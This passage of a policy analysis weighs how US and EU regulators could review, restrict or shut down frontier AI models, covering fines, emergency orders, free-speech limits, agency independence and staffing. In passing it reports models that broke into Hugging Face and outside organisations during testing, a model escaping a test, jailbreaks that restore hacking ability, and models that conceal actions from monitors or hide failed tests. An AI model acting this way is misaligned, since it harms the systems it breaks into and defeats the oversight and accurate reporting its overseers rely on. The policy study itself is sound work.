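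The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom do other work, and was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

The July 2026 amendment does not seem to have changed the threshold, the fines or these powers over models. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk applications, such as hiring software, and banned "nudification" apps. If anything, the office's job has grown. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees applications made by the company that built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

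The office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

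By the start of December, the EU AI Office had announced no fines or withdrawals. Four months is too short to judge whether the regime makes models safer, but the regime has already changed what companies can refuse. The office can demand documents that CAISI could only request. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their models' break-ins during the summer. The office judged these insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

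### Open, foreign and unreleased models

A developer that publishes a model under an open licence must still meet the European duties if the model poses systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service, so a developer that only published the weights would fall outside it. A large cloud company that hosted the same model could be covered if it earned enough from the model.

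Nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator's power over open models is useful only before publication. The regulator could require developers to run a powerful model as a hosted service for a month or two before releasing its weights, so that people find the worst problems while the developer can still fix them.

The regulator's strongest power over foreign developers would be its control of their access to the American market. The AI Office sent binding requests to several Chinese firms as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An American regulator could do the same, though a developer with no American revenue would have little to lose by ignoring it. Exempting foreign models would be worse, because it would give a further advantage to Chinese models, which Rasser notes already cost less than American ones.

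Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest case, and Europe is now facing it. During testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's got into three outside organisations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU’s AI rules face their first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reports that these cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle.

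Coverage may differ even between the two models in the Hugging Face breach. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and the other as a more advanced system still in internal testing. The Act should apply more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the unreleased model was presumably more dangerous.

Congress can avoid this argument by writing the law to cover models that a company trains or uses, not only those it releases. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would already address such uses.

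### From a patch to a shutdown

In June the Commerce Department responded to one reported weakness with an order that took two models offline worldwide. A regulator should have smaller remedies to try first:

1. Patch and monitor. The developer fixes the weakness by a set date and watches for further misuse.
2. Limited release. The developer disables a particular ability, or offers it only to vetted users.
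3. Throttling. The developer reduces how fast the model runs, how many people can use it or how much computing it gets.
4. Suspension. The developer takes the model offline until the regulator is satisfied.

Rasser would use the mildest of these measures for a narrow jailbreak, and conditional deployment for a model that gives attackers moderate help. The AI Kill Switch Act lists similar measures and usefully adds moving services that depend on a suspended model to an earlier version. Otherwise, the suspension would disrupt a hospital that uses the model to manage appointments, even though the hospital didn't cause the flaw.

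To match its orders to the danger, the regulator needs some agreement on how serious a weakness is. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has published a draft as a starting point. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, wants the government to have a central place to receive reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and set the response accordingly. It also suggests that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

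### Rasser's procedure and the AI Kill Switch Act

Rasser proposes a permanent review agency, built around CAISI, with two timetables for reviews. In an ordinary review, the agency would have 30 days before release to test the model, have a third party validate the results and write down its findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared, the agency could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would check the evidence, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days.

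The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also provides for emergency orders, but most of the details differ:

| | Rasser's agency | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible, acute threat | An incident that has already happened |
| Decision-maker | The review agency | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Outside check on the evidence | Independent validation | Consultation with two other officials |
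| Time limit on an order | Written determination within 30 days | None in the bill |
| If officials miss a deadline | The order lapses | The company's petition fails |

Rasser's version protects developers better and lets the agency act sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for a disaster. But 72 hours is a long time if the threat is real. On the June timetable, a review that began on Friday evening could have left Fable online until Monday. The agency should be able to issue its temporary order as soon as it has enough evidence.

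The Lieu bill's triggers are oddly broad. They include unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage, but also any case, outside structured testing, in which a model conceals an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Neither of the latter two requires a minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that hid a failed test might qualify. The Secretary's response would have to be "proportionate", which offers some protection, but a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same complaint about emergency powers in other recent proposals.

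Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that officials are more likely to misuse such a power than to stop an intrusion with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. That could happen with any minimum standard, so it is a weak argument for having none. The least controversial part of the bill, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their models down, is probably the best. Without it, a company might discover only in an emergency that it can't shut a model down.

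### When the government misses a deadline

If a product is approved when the regulator misses its deadline, the regulator has a strong reason to be punctual, but a developer with something to hide has a reason to answer slowly. If the product stays blocked instead, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate, but an understaffed or hostile agency can stop a product by doing nothing.

The better default when the regulator misses its deadline depends on whether a mistaken approval can be reversed. A developer can take down a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Automatic approval is therefore a tolerable risk for most hosted models but a poor one for powerful open-weight models.

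If the testers have found nothing alarming by day 30, the model should go ahead. If they have already made an adverse written finding, the regulator could get one short extension, like the one the Institute for Security and Technology suggests for CAISI. After that, it would have to persuade a judge to keep the block in place.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, submits a model called Heron to an agency that follows Rasser's timetable. The law says a model poses a moderate cyber risk if it substantially helps skilled attackers but doesn't let beginners carry out a serious attack alone. All the numbers are invented.

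- Day 1. Larkfield hands over Heron, with and without its safeguards, and a release plan. The agency confirms that nothing is missing.
- Days 2–9. Testers set Heron, without safeguards, to break into 40 simulated company networks. It gets into nine. The best model already on sale gets into four.
- Day 10. The agency sends Larkfield a preliminary finding of moderate cyber risk, with the evidence.
- Day 12. Larkfield disputes the test. It says that nine against four could be luck, and that several networks resemble published exercises whose solutions Heron may have memorised.
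- Days 13–21. An outside evaluator builds 120 new networks. Heron gets into 30 of them and the older model into 12. Luck would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.
- Day 22. The evaluator reports a jailbreak that gets past Heron's safeguards and restores most of its hacking ability.
- Day 25. At a hearing, agency staff ask for release to vetted users only. Larkfield offers to fix the jailbreak and block requests for working exploits.
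- Day 28. The agency issues its final order. Vetted defenders can have the full model now. The public can have it once Larkfield has made both changes and the evaluator has checked them. Larkfield must report attempts to get around the block every week, and the order lapses after 90 days unless the agency makes a new finding.
- Day 36. The changes pass, and Heron goes on sale.

Larkfield was right about the first test but wrong about Heron. The retest took just nine of the 30 days because a computer can run a hacking test overnight. A disputed test of biological risk could take months to repeat. If the evaluator had needed until day 33, the agency would have had no validated finding by its deadline and, under Rasser's rule, could not have kept restricting Heron.

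### Free speech, due process and secret evidence

Larkfield could also argue that the agency had no right to make it wait, because publishing a model is speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program, sued. A federal trial court held that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but never ruled on the question.

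Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A court might well agree, because people can learn from reading source code but can learn almost nothing from reading several hundred billion numbers. Even if weights are speech, the government can restrict what software does more easily than what it expresses. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. A model's answers are harder to restrict, because Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect what people use models to write.

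Requiring permission before publication is a prior restraint, the restriction American courts trust least. They sometimes allow one if the procedure is fair. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law and said that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI models would probably survive under this framework.

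If courts applied the Freedman test to models, ARI's 72-hour order would fare well, and so would Anthropic's draft bill, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge. Rasser's procedure has the short deadlines and burden of proof that the test requires, but the developer, rather than the government, might have to start the lawsuit. The AI Kill Switch Act would fare poorly, because an order could last indefinitely and the Secretary could reject a petition by ignoring it for five days.

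Limiting the regulator to a few grave dangers helps here too. An order to stop a model from writing exploits has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, whereas an order to correct its politics would almost certainly fail in court. Classifying AI research would be much riskier than reviewing models because, according to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

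Due process is less of an obstacle. Mark and Scher call the concerns negligible, although they advise regulators to spell out what a developer is entitled to, and from what point in development. If the danger is urgent, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for a law that let regulators shut down dangerous surface mines immediately and provided for a prompt hearing.

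Secret evidence is a bigger problem. Under the Ralls decision, a company can see the unclassified evidence against it but not the classified evidence. A judge can read the classified evidence without the company present, but then hears only the government's explanation of it. In Heron's case, Larkfield could not have objected to the 40 networks if the agency had refused to describe them.

Congress could require the agency to give the developer an unclassified summary, let a lawyer with a security clearance see the rest, and have a cleared evaluator repeat any disputed test. A 1980 law that lets judges in criminal trials substitute summaries for classified documents is a model for the first step. The AI Kill Switch Act protects companies' submissions from public-records requests but has no procedure for classified evidence.

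### State laws and preemption

Three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress debates the issue. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits.

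None of these laws requires developers to get a model approved. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. California therefore lets companies choose their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check, and the results could inform a federal law. California may also set baseline safety standards itself, since it published recommendations for them in November 2026.

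Supporters of full preemption want Congress to displace all state regulation of AI. They argue that a model is the same in every state, so the strictest state would in effect set national policy, and that states lack the security clearances and access to intelligence needed to judge a national-security risk. This is a strong argument against 50 separate licensing systems, but a much weaker one against the laws that states have actually passed. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when lives are at risk, would meet both California's and New York's deadlines. Congress can't give the largest developers a single set of rules anyway, because they also have to answer to the European AI Office.

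Opponents of any preemption point out that states acted when Congress didn't. State laws also offer protection if the federal regulator is weak. The White House removed CAISI's director and stopped its reports within a few months, but it can't dismiss California's attorney general. However, without preemption, state and federal officials could give a developer conflicting orders in an emergency.

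ARI takes a middle position that seems right. Federal law would displace state law only for specific jobs that Congress gives the federal regulator, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, and only if the federal rules meet minimum conditions. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. A developer that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law if its model hurt someone.

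If the FRONTIER Act passed in late 2027 and displaced state rules at once, Illinois would lose its audits just before they began and long before federal checks replaced them. Congress could prevent that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

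## Who would run the regulator, and what would keep it competent and within bounds

Most proposals let one official or a small board decide whether to hold back a frontier model, so it matters a great deal who can hire and fire them. The Commerce Department issued the June export order, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seems to have had less influence.

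### Where to put it

Commerce would be the quickest choice, because it already has CAISI's testers and their agreements with developers. But it also promotes the AI industry, and a similar conflict between promoting and regulating an industry led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. It also isn't clear who runs the testing office now. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* described the office, by then renamed CAISSI, as reporting directly to the head of NIST. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the office. Three of its senior staff were to move to the White House and report to those two officials.

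The Energy Department has the national laboratories, whose specialists the regulator would have to borrow if it were housed in any other agency. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. That agreement could help with testing, but it makes the department a business partner of firms it would regulate.

Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals and utilities defend their networks and would know whom to warn about a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department's secretary shut models down. But the department has less expertise in biological and nuclear weapons than the Energy Department's laboratories, and its cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

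In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* (2025), the campaign group ControlAI proposed that Congress move the testing office out of Commerce and make it an independent body led by commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. ControlAI accepts that leaving Commerce has drawbacks, and names Energy, Homeland Security and a committee of several departments as alternatives. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American developers. This is another objection to using the NSA as the reviewer.

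In the long run, the regulator should probably be a separate agency, so that its head isn't also responsible for promoting AI companies. But a new agency needs offices, computers and a personnel department before it can test anything. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010. Congress could start the regulator inside the Commerce Department with CAISI's staff, set a date for it to become a separate agency, and let it use the Energy Department's laboratories from the beginning.

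### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of independence

ControlAI's panel would look much like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms. By law, the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

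On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to remove the subordinates who use it. He identified three executive powers at the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that set thresholds, ordered developers to withdraw models and sued for fines would have all three.

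The Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld removal protection for its governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration lost because it hadn't let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency could hardly claim a history like the Fed's.

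Fixed terms are still lawful, but the president can end one early. Rasser, writing less than a month after the ruling, still counted on fixed terms to help make his proposed review agency durable. They would now do little more than require the president to seek Senate confirmation of an appointee at regular intervals.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require, for example, Senate confirmation of members, a quorum, or more than a simple majority for a decision. Suppose a five-member AI commission, split 3–2 between the parties, needed four votes to block a model. The president's party couldn't block a critic's model without a vote from the other party. But a president who wanted no model blocked could fire two members and leave their seats empty.

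Requiring a judge's approval has the same limitation. A rule like the one in Anthropic's draft bill would protect well against a vindictive order, because the president can't fire federal judges, but it wouldn't help if the agency never asked a judge to stop a favoured company's model.

The head of a body that only tests and reports may be easier to protect from dismissal by the president than the head of one that gives orders. The Court noted that an earlier case had treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" differently from executive power, but it didn't settle how far that exception goes. It also left open whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officers whom an agency's head appoints. Congress could therefore try to protect the director of a testing office and leave the power to issue orders with an official whom the president can dismiss. The June ruling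 strengthens the case for separating testing from enforcement.

Congress should also plan for the Supreme Court striking down the limits on the president's power to fire the agency's leaders. When the Court finds such limits unconstitutional, it usually removes that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. The president would then control an agency that Congress had made powerful only because it expected the agency to be independent. Congress could write the statute so that the agency's blocking power lapses if the Court strikes down the limits.

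### How many evaluators it would need

The average number of reviews under way equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the length of a review. The workloads and team size here are illustrative. If developers submit 40 models a year and each review takes 30 days, the agency has

40 × 30/365 = 3.3 reviews at once

With 15 evaluators on each, it needs about 50. If three developers each release four models in seven weeks, it has

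12 × 30/49 = 7.3 reviews at once

and needs about 110. The last column of the table uses $253,100, the usual ceiling for specially approved federal salaries in 2026, and leaves out benefits.

| Workload | Reviews at once | Evaluators | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models a year, 30 days each | 3.3 | 50 | $13 million |
| 40 models a year, 60 days each | 6.6 | 100 | $25 million |
| 12 models in seven weeks, 30 days each | 7.3 | 110 | $28 million |

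An agency with only enough staff for the average number of reviews would often be short of people. If 40 models a year arrived at random, more than three would be under review about 40% of the time. Six teams, or 90 evaluators, would be enough about 95% of the time. Real releases are probably more clustered than random arrivals, because developers tend to respond to a rival's launch with one of their own.

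### Pay, clearances and secure computers

In February 2026, NIST advertised a job for a CAISI evaluator in San Francisco at $121,785 to $197,200 (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the cap on most federal workers' pay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. That would be roughly $400,000, and experienced researchers earn more.

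The government can already pay that much in special cases. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), from the federal personnel office (OPM), explains that the president may approve salaries above the usual $253,100 ceiling for critical jobs. Trump has approved up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts, but they are for investment programmes in areas such as critical minerals. Paying 110 evaluators $400,000 each would cost $44 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will need about $100 million a year in total, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

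Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that the office should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A federal programme called Tech Force already lets specialists take leave from a private employer and keep their deferred pay. At an AI regulator, this could create conflicts of interest, because researchers' deferred pay is often stock in a developer. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own holdings, so the agency would have to grant waivers or keep these recruits off some of the most important reviews.

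Waiting for a security clearance uses up another part of a short tour. An evaluator who stays for two years and waits eight months for a clearance can't do classified work for a third of that time. The agency could reduce the loss by clearing people before they start and by keeping a reserve of cleared specialists in universities and national laboratories.

Secure computing would initially cost more than the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists wants tests that need a model's weights to run in a core facility with no connection to outside networks, and less sensitive work to run on the Department of Energy's computers. It estimates that setting up the whole office would cost $155–275 million, or five to ten years of the $28 million annual payroll. Construction of the facility would not begin until the second year.

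Low pay isn't the only obstacle to hiring. NIST advertised for evaluators under a faster hiring procedure because of a "severe shortage of candidates". Yet by the end of September, its careers page listed all six of the office's teams as not hiring. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build expertise before they regulate, since recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years. A law that gave the agency power before it had staff would reverse this order.

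### Who pays and who tests

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, while the models it tests became far more capable. Fees would probably be a steadier source of money than appropriations. ControlAI proposes charging developers, as the FDA charges drug companies. If five developers split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, or about 0.6% of the annual AI spending of a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold.

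An agency funded by company fees risks coming to regard the companies as its customers. A fixed annual charge, set by law, would help because the agency would get the same money whatever it decided. Hourly billing, like the NRC's, is worse because the agency earns more when a review is slow. Congress could also use ordinary tax revenue to pay the staff who set the standards, and use fees only for tests.

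Neither funding source protects an agency from a president who wants it to do less. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting head declined to request the next instalment.

Government staff should handle classified threats, disputed results and models with abilities nobody has seen before. Accredited private evaluators could run routine tests and add staff in busy months. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further, proposing a compulsory licence based on audits by approved private firms, with automatic approval after a set time. That would suit a small agency, but it could make the auditor's opinion final whenever the agency was overloaded.

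The regulator should choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from the common fund. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks objects that METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Shared donors and friendships don't prove that METR's findings are biased, but a rival whose model METR examined could reasonably complain if Anthropic had helped choose METR.

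### Capture by the leading developers

A regulator depends on developers for information, for experienced recruits and often for its staff's next jobs. Its officials can come to share the companies' view of what is practical even if no one offers a bribe. Signs of this would include thresholds that match what the leading companies already do, many evaluators leaving for the same two or three firms, and meetings that smaller companies learn about only afterwards.

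Companies can also influence the government when there is no regulator. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Fable directly to Bessent. Rasser calls letting a private, unvalidated claim decide a public question "the very definition of capture". An agency required to repeat the test would at least have had to check Amazon's work.

Federal law already stops former officials from lobbying the government on particular matters they handled, but it usually lets them take a job with the company concerned. In banking, the senior examiner responsible for a bank must generally wait a year before working for it. A similar rule for AI would be useful, but there are only about five frontier developers, so a ban covering all of them would close off most of the field and make recruitment harder. The government could pay people during the wait. If 20 evaluators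 left each year, paying each a year's salary of $253,100 would cost about $5 million annually.

Publishing test results would also let outsiders check whether the agency had become too lenient. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Sen. Budd's office adds that published findings help later researchers. The agency would have to withhold anything that would help attackers, which may be what outsiders most need to judge its work.

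### Retaliation and favouritism

A president who can fire the regulator's head can press the agency to delay a critic's model or speed up approval of a friend's. The clearest sign of such pressure would be different treatment of models with the same weakness. In June the export order covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic found that several others could produce the same exploit.

The agency should have to give written reasons for every restriction, run the same test on comparable models, and keep a public log of contacts with the White House about particular companies. A restricted developer could then show a judge that a rival with similar test results had not been restricted. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm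 Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But much of the evidence may be classified, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. Favouritism is harder to challenge than an unfair restriction, because a company that gets an easy review won't sue and its competitors may have no right to.

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could look for both problems. But Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because it works for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the GAO review the larger CAISI after three years. The GAO could also examine classified decisions soon after the agency made them and report to the relevant committees.

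### Mission creep

Each new AI scandal would tempt Congress or the White House to hand the problem to whichever agency already had experts and legal powers. Sacks, quoted by Freedom Bunker, predicts the worst version of this, a federal department that approves models only after developers address its concerns about "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought".

None of the narrow bills would give an agency that job, but some proposals are much broader than they first appear. ControlAI's proposal would require a licence for applications built on a licensed model, and developers would have to declare each application's purpose and industry. An agency created to prevent catastrophes could therefore have to review accounting software. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause.

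The best protection against mission creep is a statute that lists every danger the agency may act on and bars it from imposing conditions about lawful opinions. The agency should publish the threshold for each danger, even if the test questions stay secret. An order that nobody could trace to a listed danger would be an early sign of mission creep.

A closed list of dangers can become outdated, as can a numerical threshold written into law. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Congress could let the agency update thresholds but keep the power to change the list of dangers for itself.

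An expiry date would force Congress to review the regulator. The Federation of American Scientists suggests an initial authorisation of five years, with annual reports to Congress. But Congress often continues to fund programmes after their authorisation expires, so the statute would have to end the regulator's power to issue orders, not just its authority to spend money.

### Slow review

An agency can become slow because it has too few people or because its officials fear blame for approving something dangerous. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sacks's prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He would be right about an agency with three teams, enough for about 36 models a year, if 12 models arrived in seven weeks. The agency would finish about five in that time, and clearing the other seven would take another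 70 days, even if nobody submitted anything new.

A statutory deadline would limit the wait, but officials can meet one by approving models carelessly or by calling applications incomplete. The agency should therefore publish how long its reviews take, how often it pauses the deadline and how many models it clears on the last day. A rise in any of these would be a warning. Outsiders could also check whether models cleared on the last day caused more problems later, as researchers did for drugs.

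### Leaks of secrets

Testing a model puts both sides' secrets at risk. The developer's weights could leak, and so could the evaluator's questions, which describe how to attack a power grid or make a weapon. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service has to send the questions in readable form. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the weights, but researchers led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a privacy-technology nonprofit, know of no developer that has handed over unencrypted frontier weights to protect an evaluator's test.

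Trask and colleagues ran a "double-blind" evaluation intended to keep each side's material from the other. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family. The approach is promising, but a 30-day examination of a frontier agent that can use software tools would be much harder to run this way.

For the most sensitive tests, the regulator would still need its own isolated computers, limits on how much any one person can copy, and records of who opened what. If a model's score jumped on the secret questions but not on fresh ones of the same kind, the secret questions might have leaked. These measures would not fully protect against a trusted insider. The regulator would hold several companies' models in one place, so it should delete its copy of each model soon after the review.

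### The case against a regulator

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute points out that America had no federal internet agency during the digital revolution. The institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes him as seeing no more need for a "Department of AI". Sacks calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Their objections concern competition, competence and China.

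Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can spread over more sales. A $20 million review is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million one. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* warns that licensing can keep start-ups out of the market. The effects of Europe's privacy law give some support to this. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found in 2022 that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

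But that law applied to nearly every app, while a narrow regulator would exempt almost every AI company. Kahn reports that Amodei told his critics Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. The exemption doesn't help a company that is about to cross the threshold, and such a company might stay small or sell itself to a leader. Nobody has good data on this for frontier AI, and California's disclosure law is less than a year old.

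Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning, because it approved no new major airlines in 40 years. But the board regulated routes and fares, and a new airline had to show that the public needed its service. Congress later abolished the board but kept the FAA, which regulates safety. An AI regulator should likewise have no power to consider whether the market needs another model.

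Critics also doubt that officials can keep up. AEI asks how a government could certify a model as safe when the model's developers can't eliminate its mistakes. A government can't, and the agency shouldn't issue such a certificate. Testers can still find particular dangers, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it discovered weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they are much less able to show that a model has none.

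No one knows how often a 30-day review would miss a serious danger. The agency could estimate this by occasionally testing its evaluators with models in which researchers had hidden a dangerous ability. If the evaluators missed half of these abilities, Congress would have a good reason to reconsider the whole system.

Officials are already making these decisions, so rejecting a regulator wouldn't keep them out. Thierer told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Sacks has warned about approval, but he defended the order against Anthropic. He would rely more on product liability, but a developer that caused a catastrophe couldn't pay more in damages than it is worth.

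The argument about China is that delay gives away the American lead. Sacks said in June that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and he expects China not to adopt the same constraints. But China does regulate its AI developers, as Lawfare also argues. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release, though much of the assessment concerns political content. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated material are stricter than American ones.

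The length and kind of delay matter more than whether China copies the rule. If every American model comes out 30 days late, but developers can train the next one in the meantime, the schedule slips by 30 days only once, however many generations follow. That would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei estimates. A long queue, or a rule that stopped training during the review, would shorten the lead much more.

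Unpredictable restrictions can also help Chinese developers. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government is studying how losing access to American models would affect its economy, partly because of the June order. A regulator with known deadlines might reassure foreign customers. Neither side has shown how much a month of lost sales and user feedback slows the next model, or how many customers switch to Chinese alternatives because of a delay. Measurement could start with the 18 days without Fable, because Anthropic should know which customers left and which came back.
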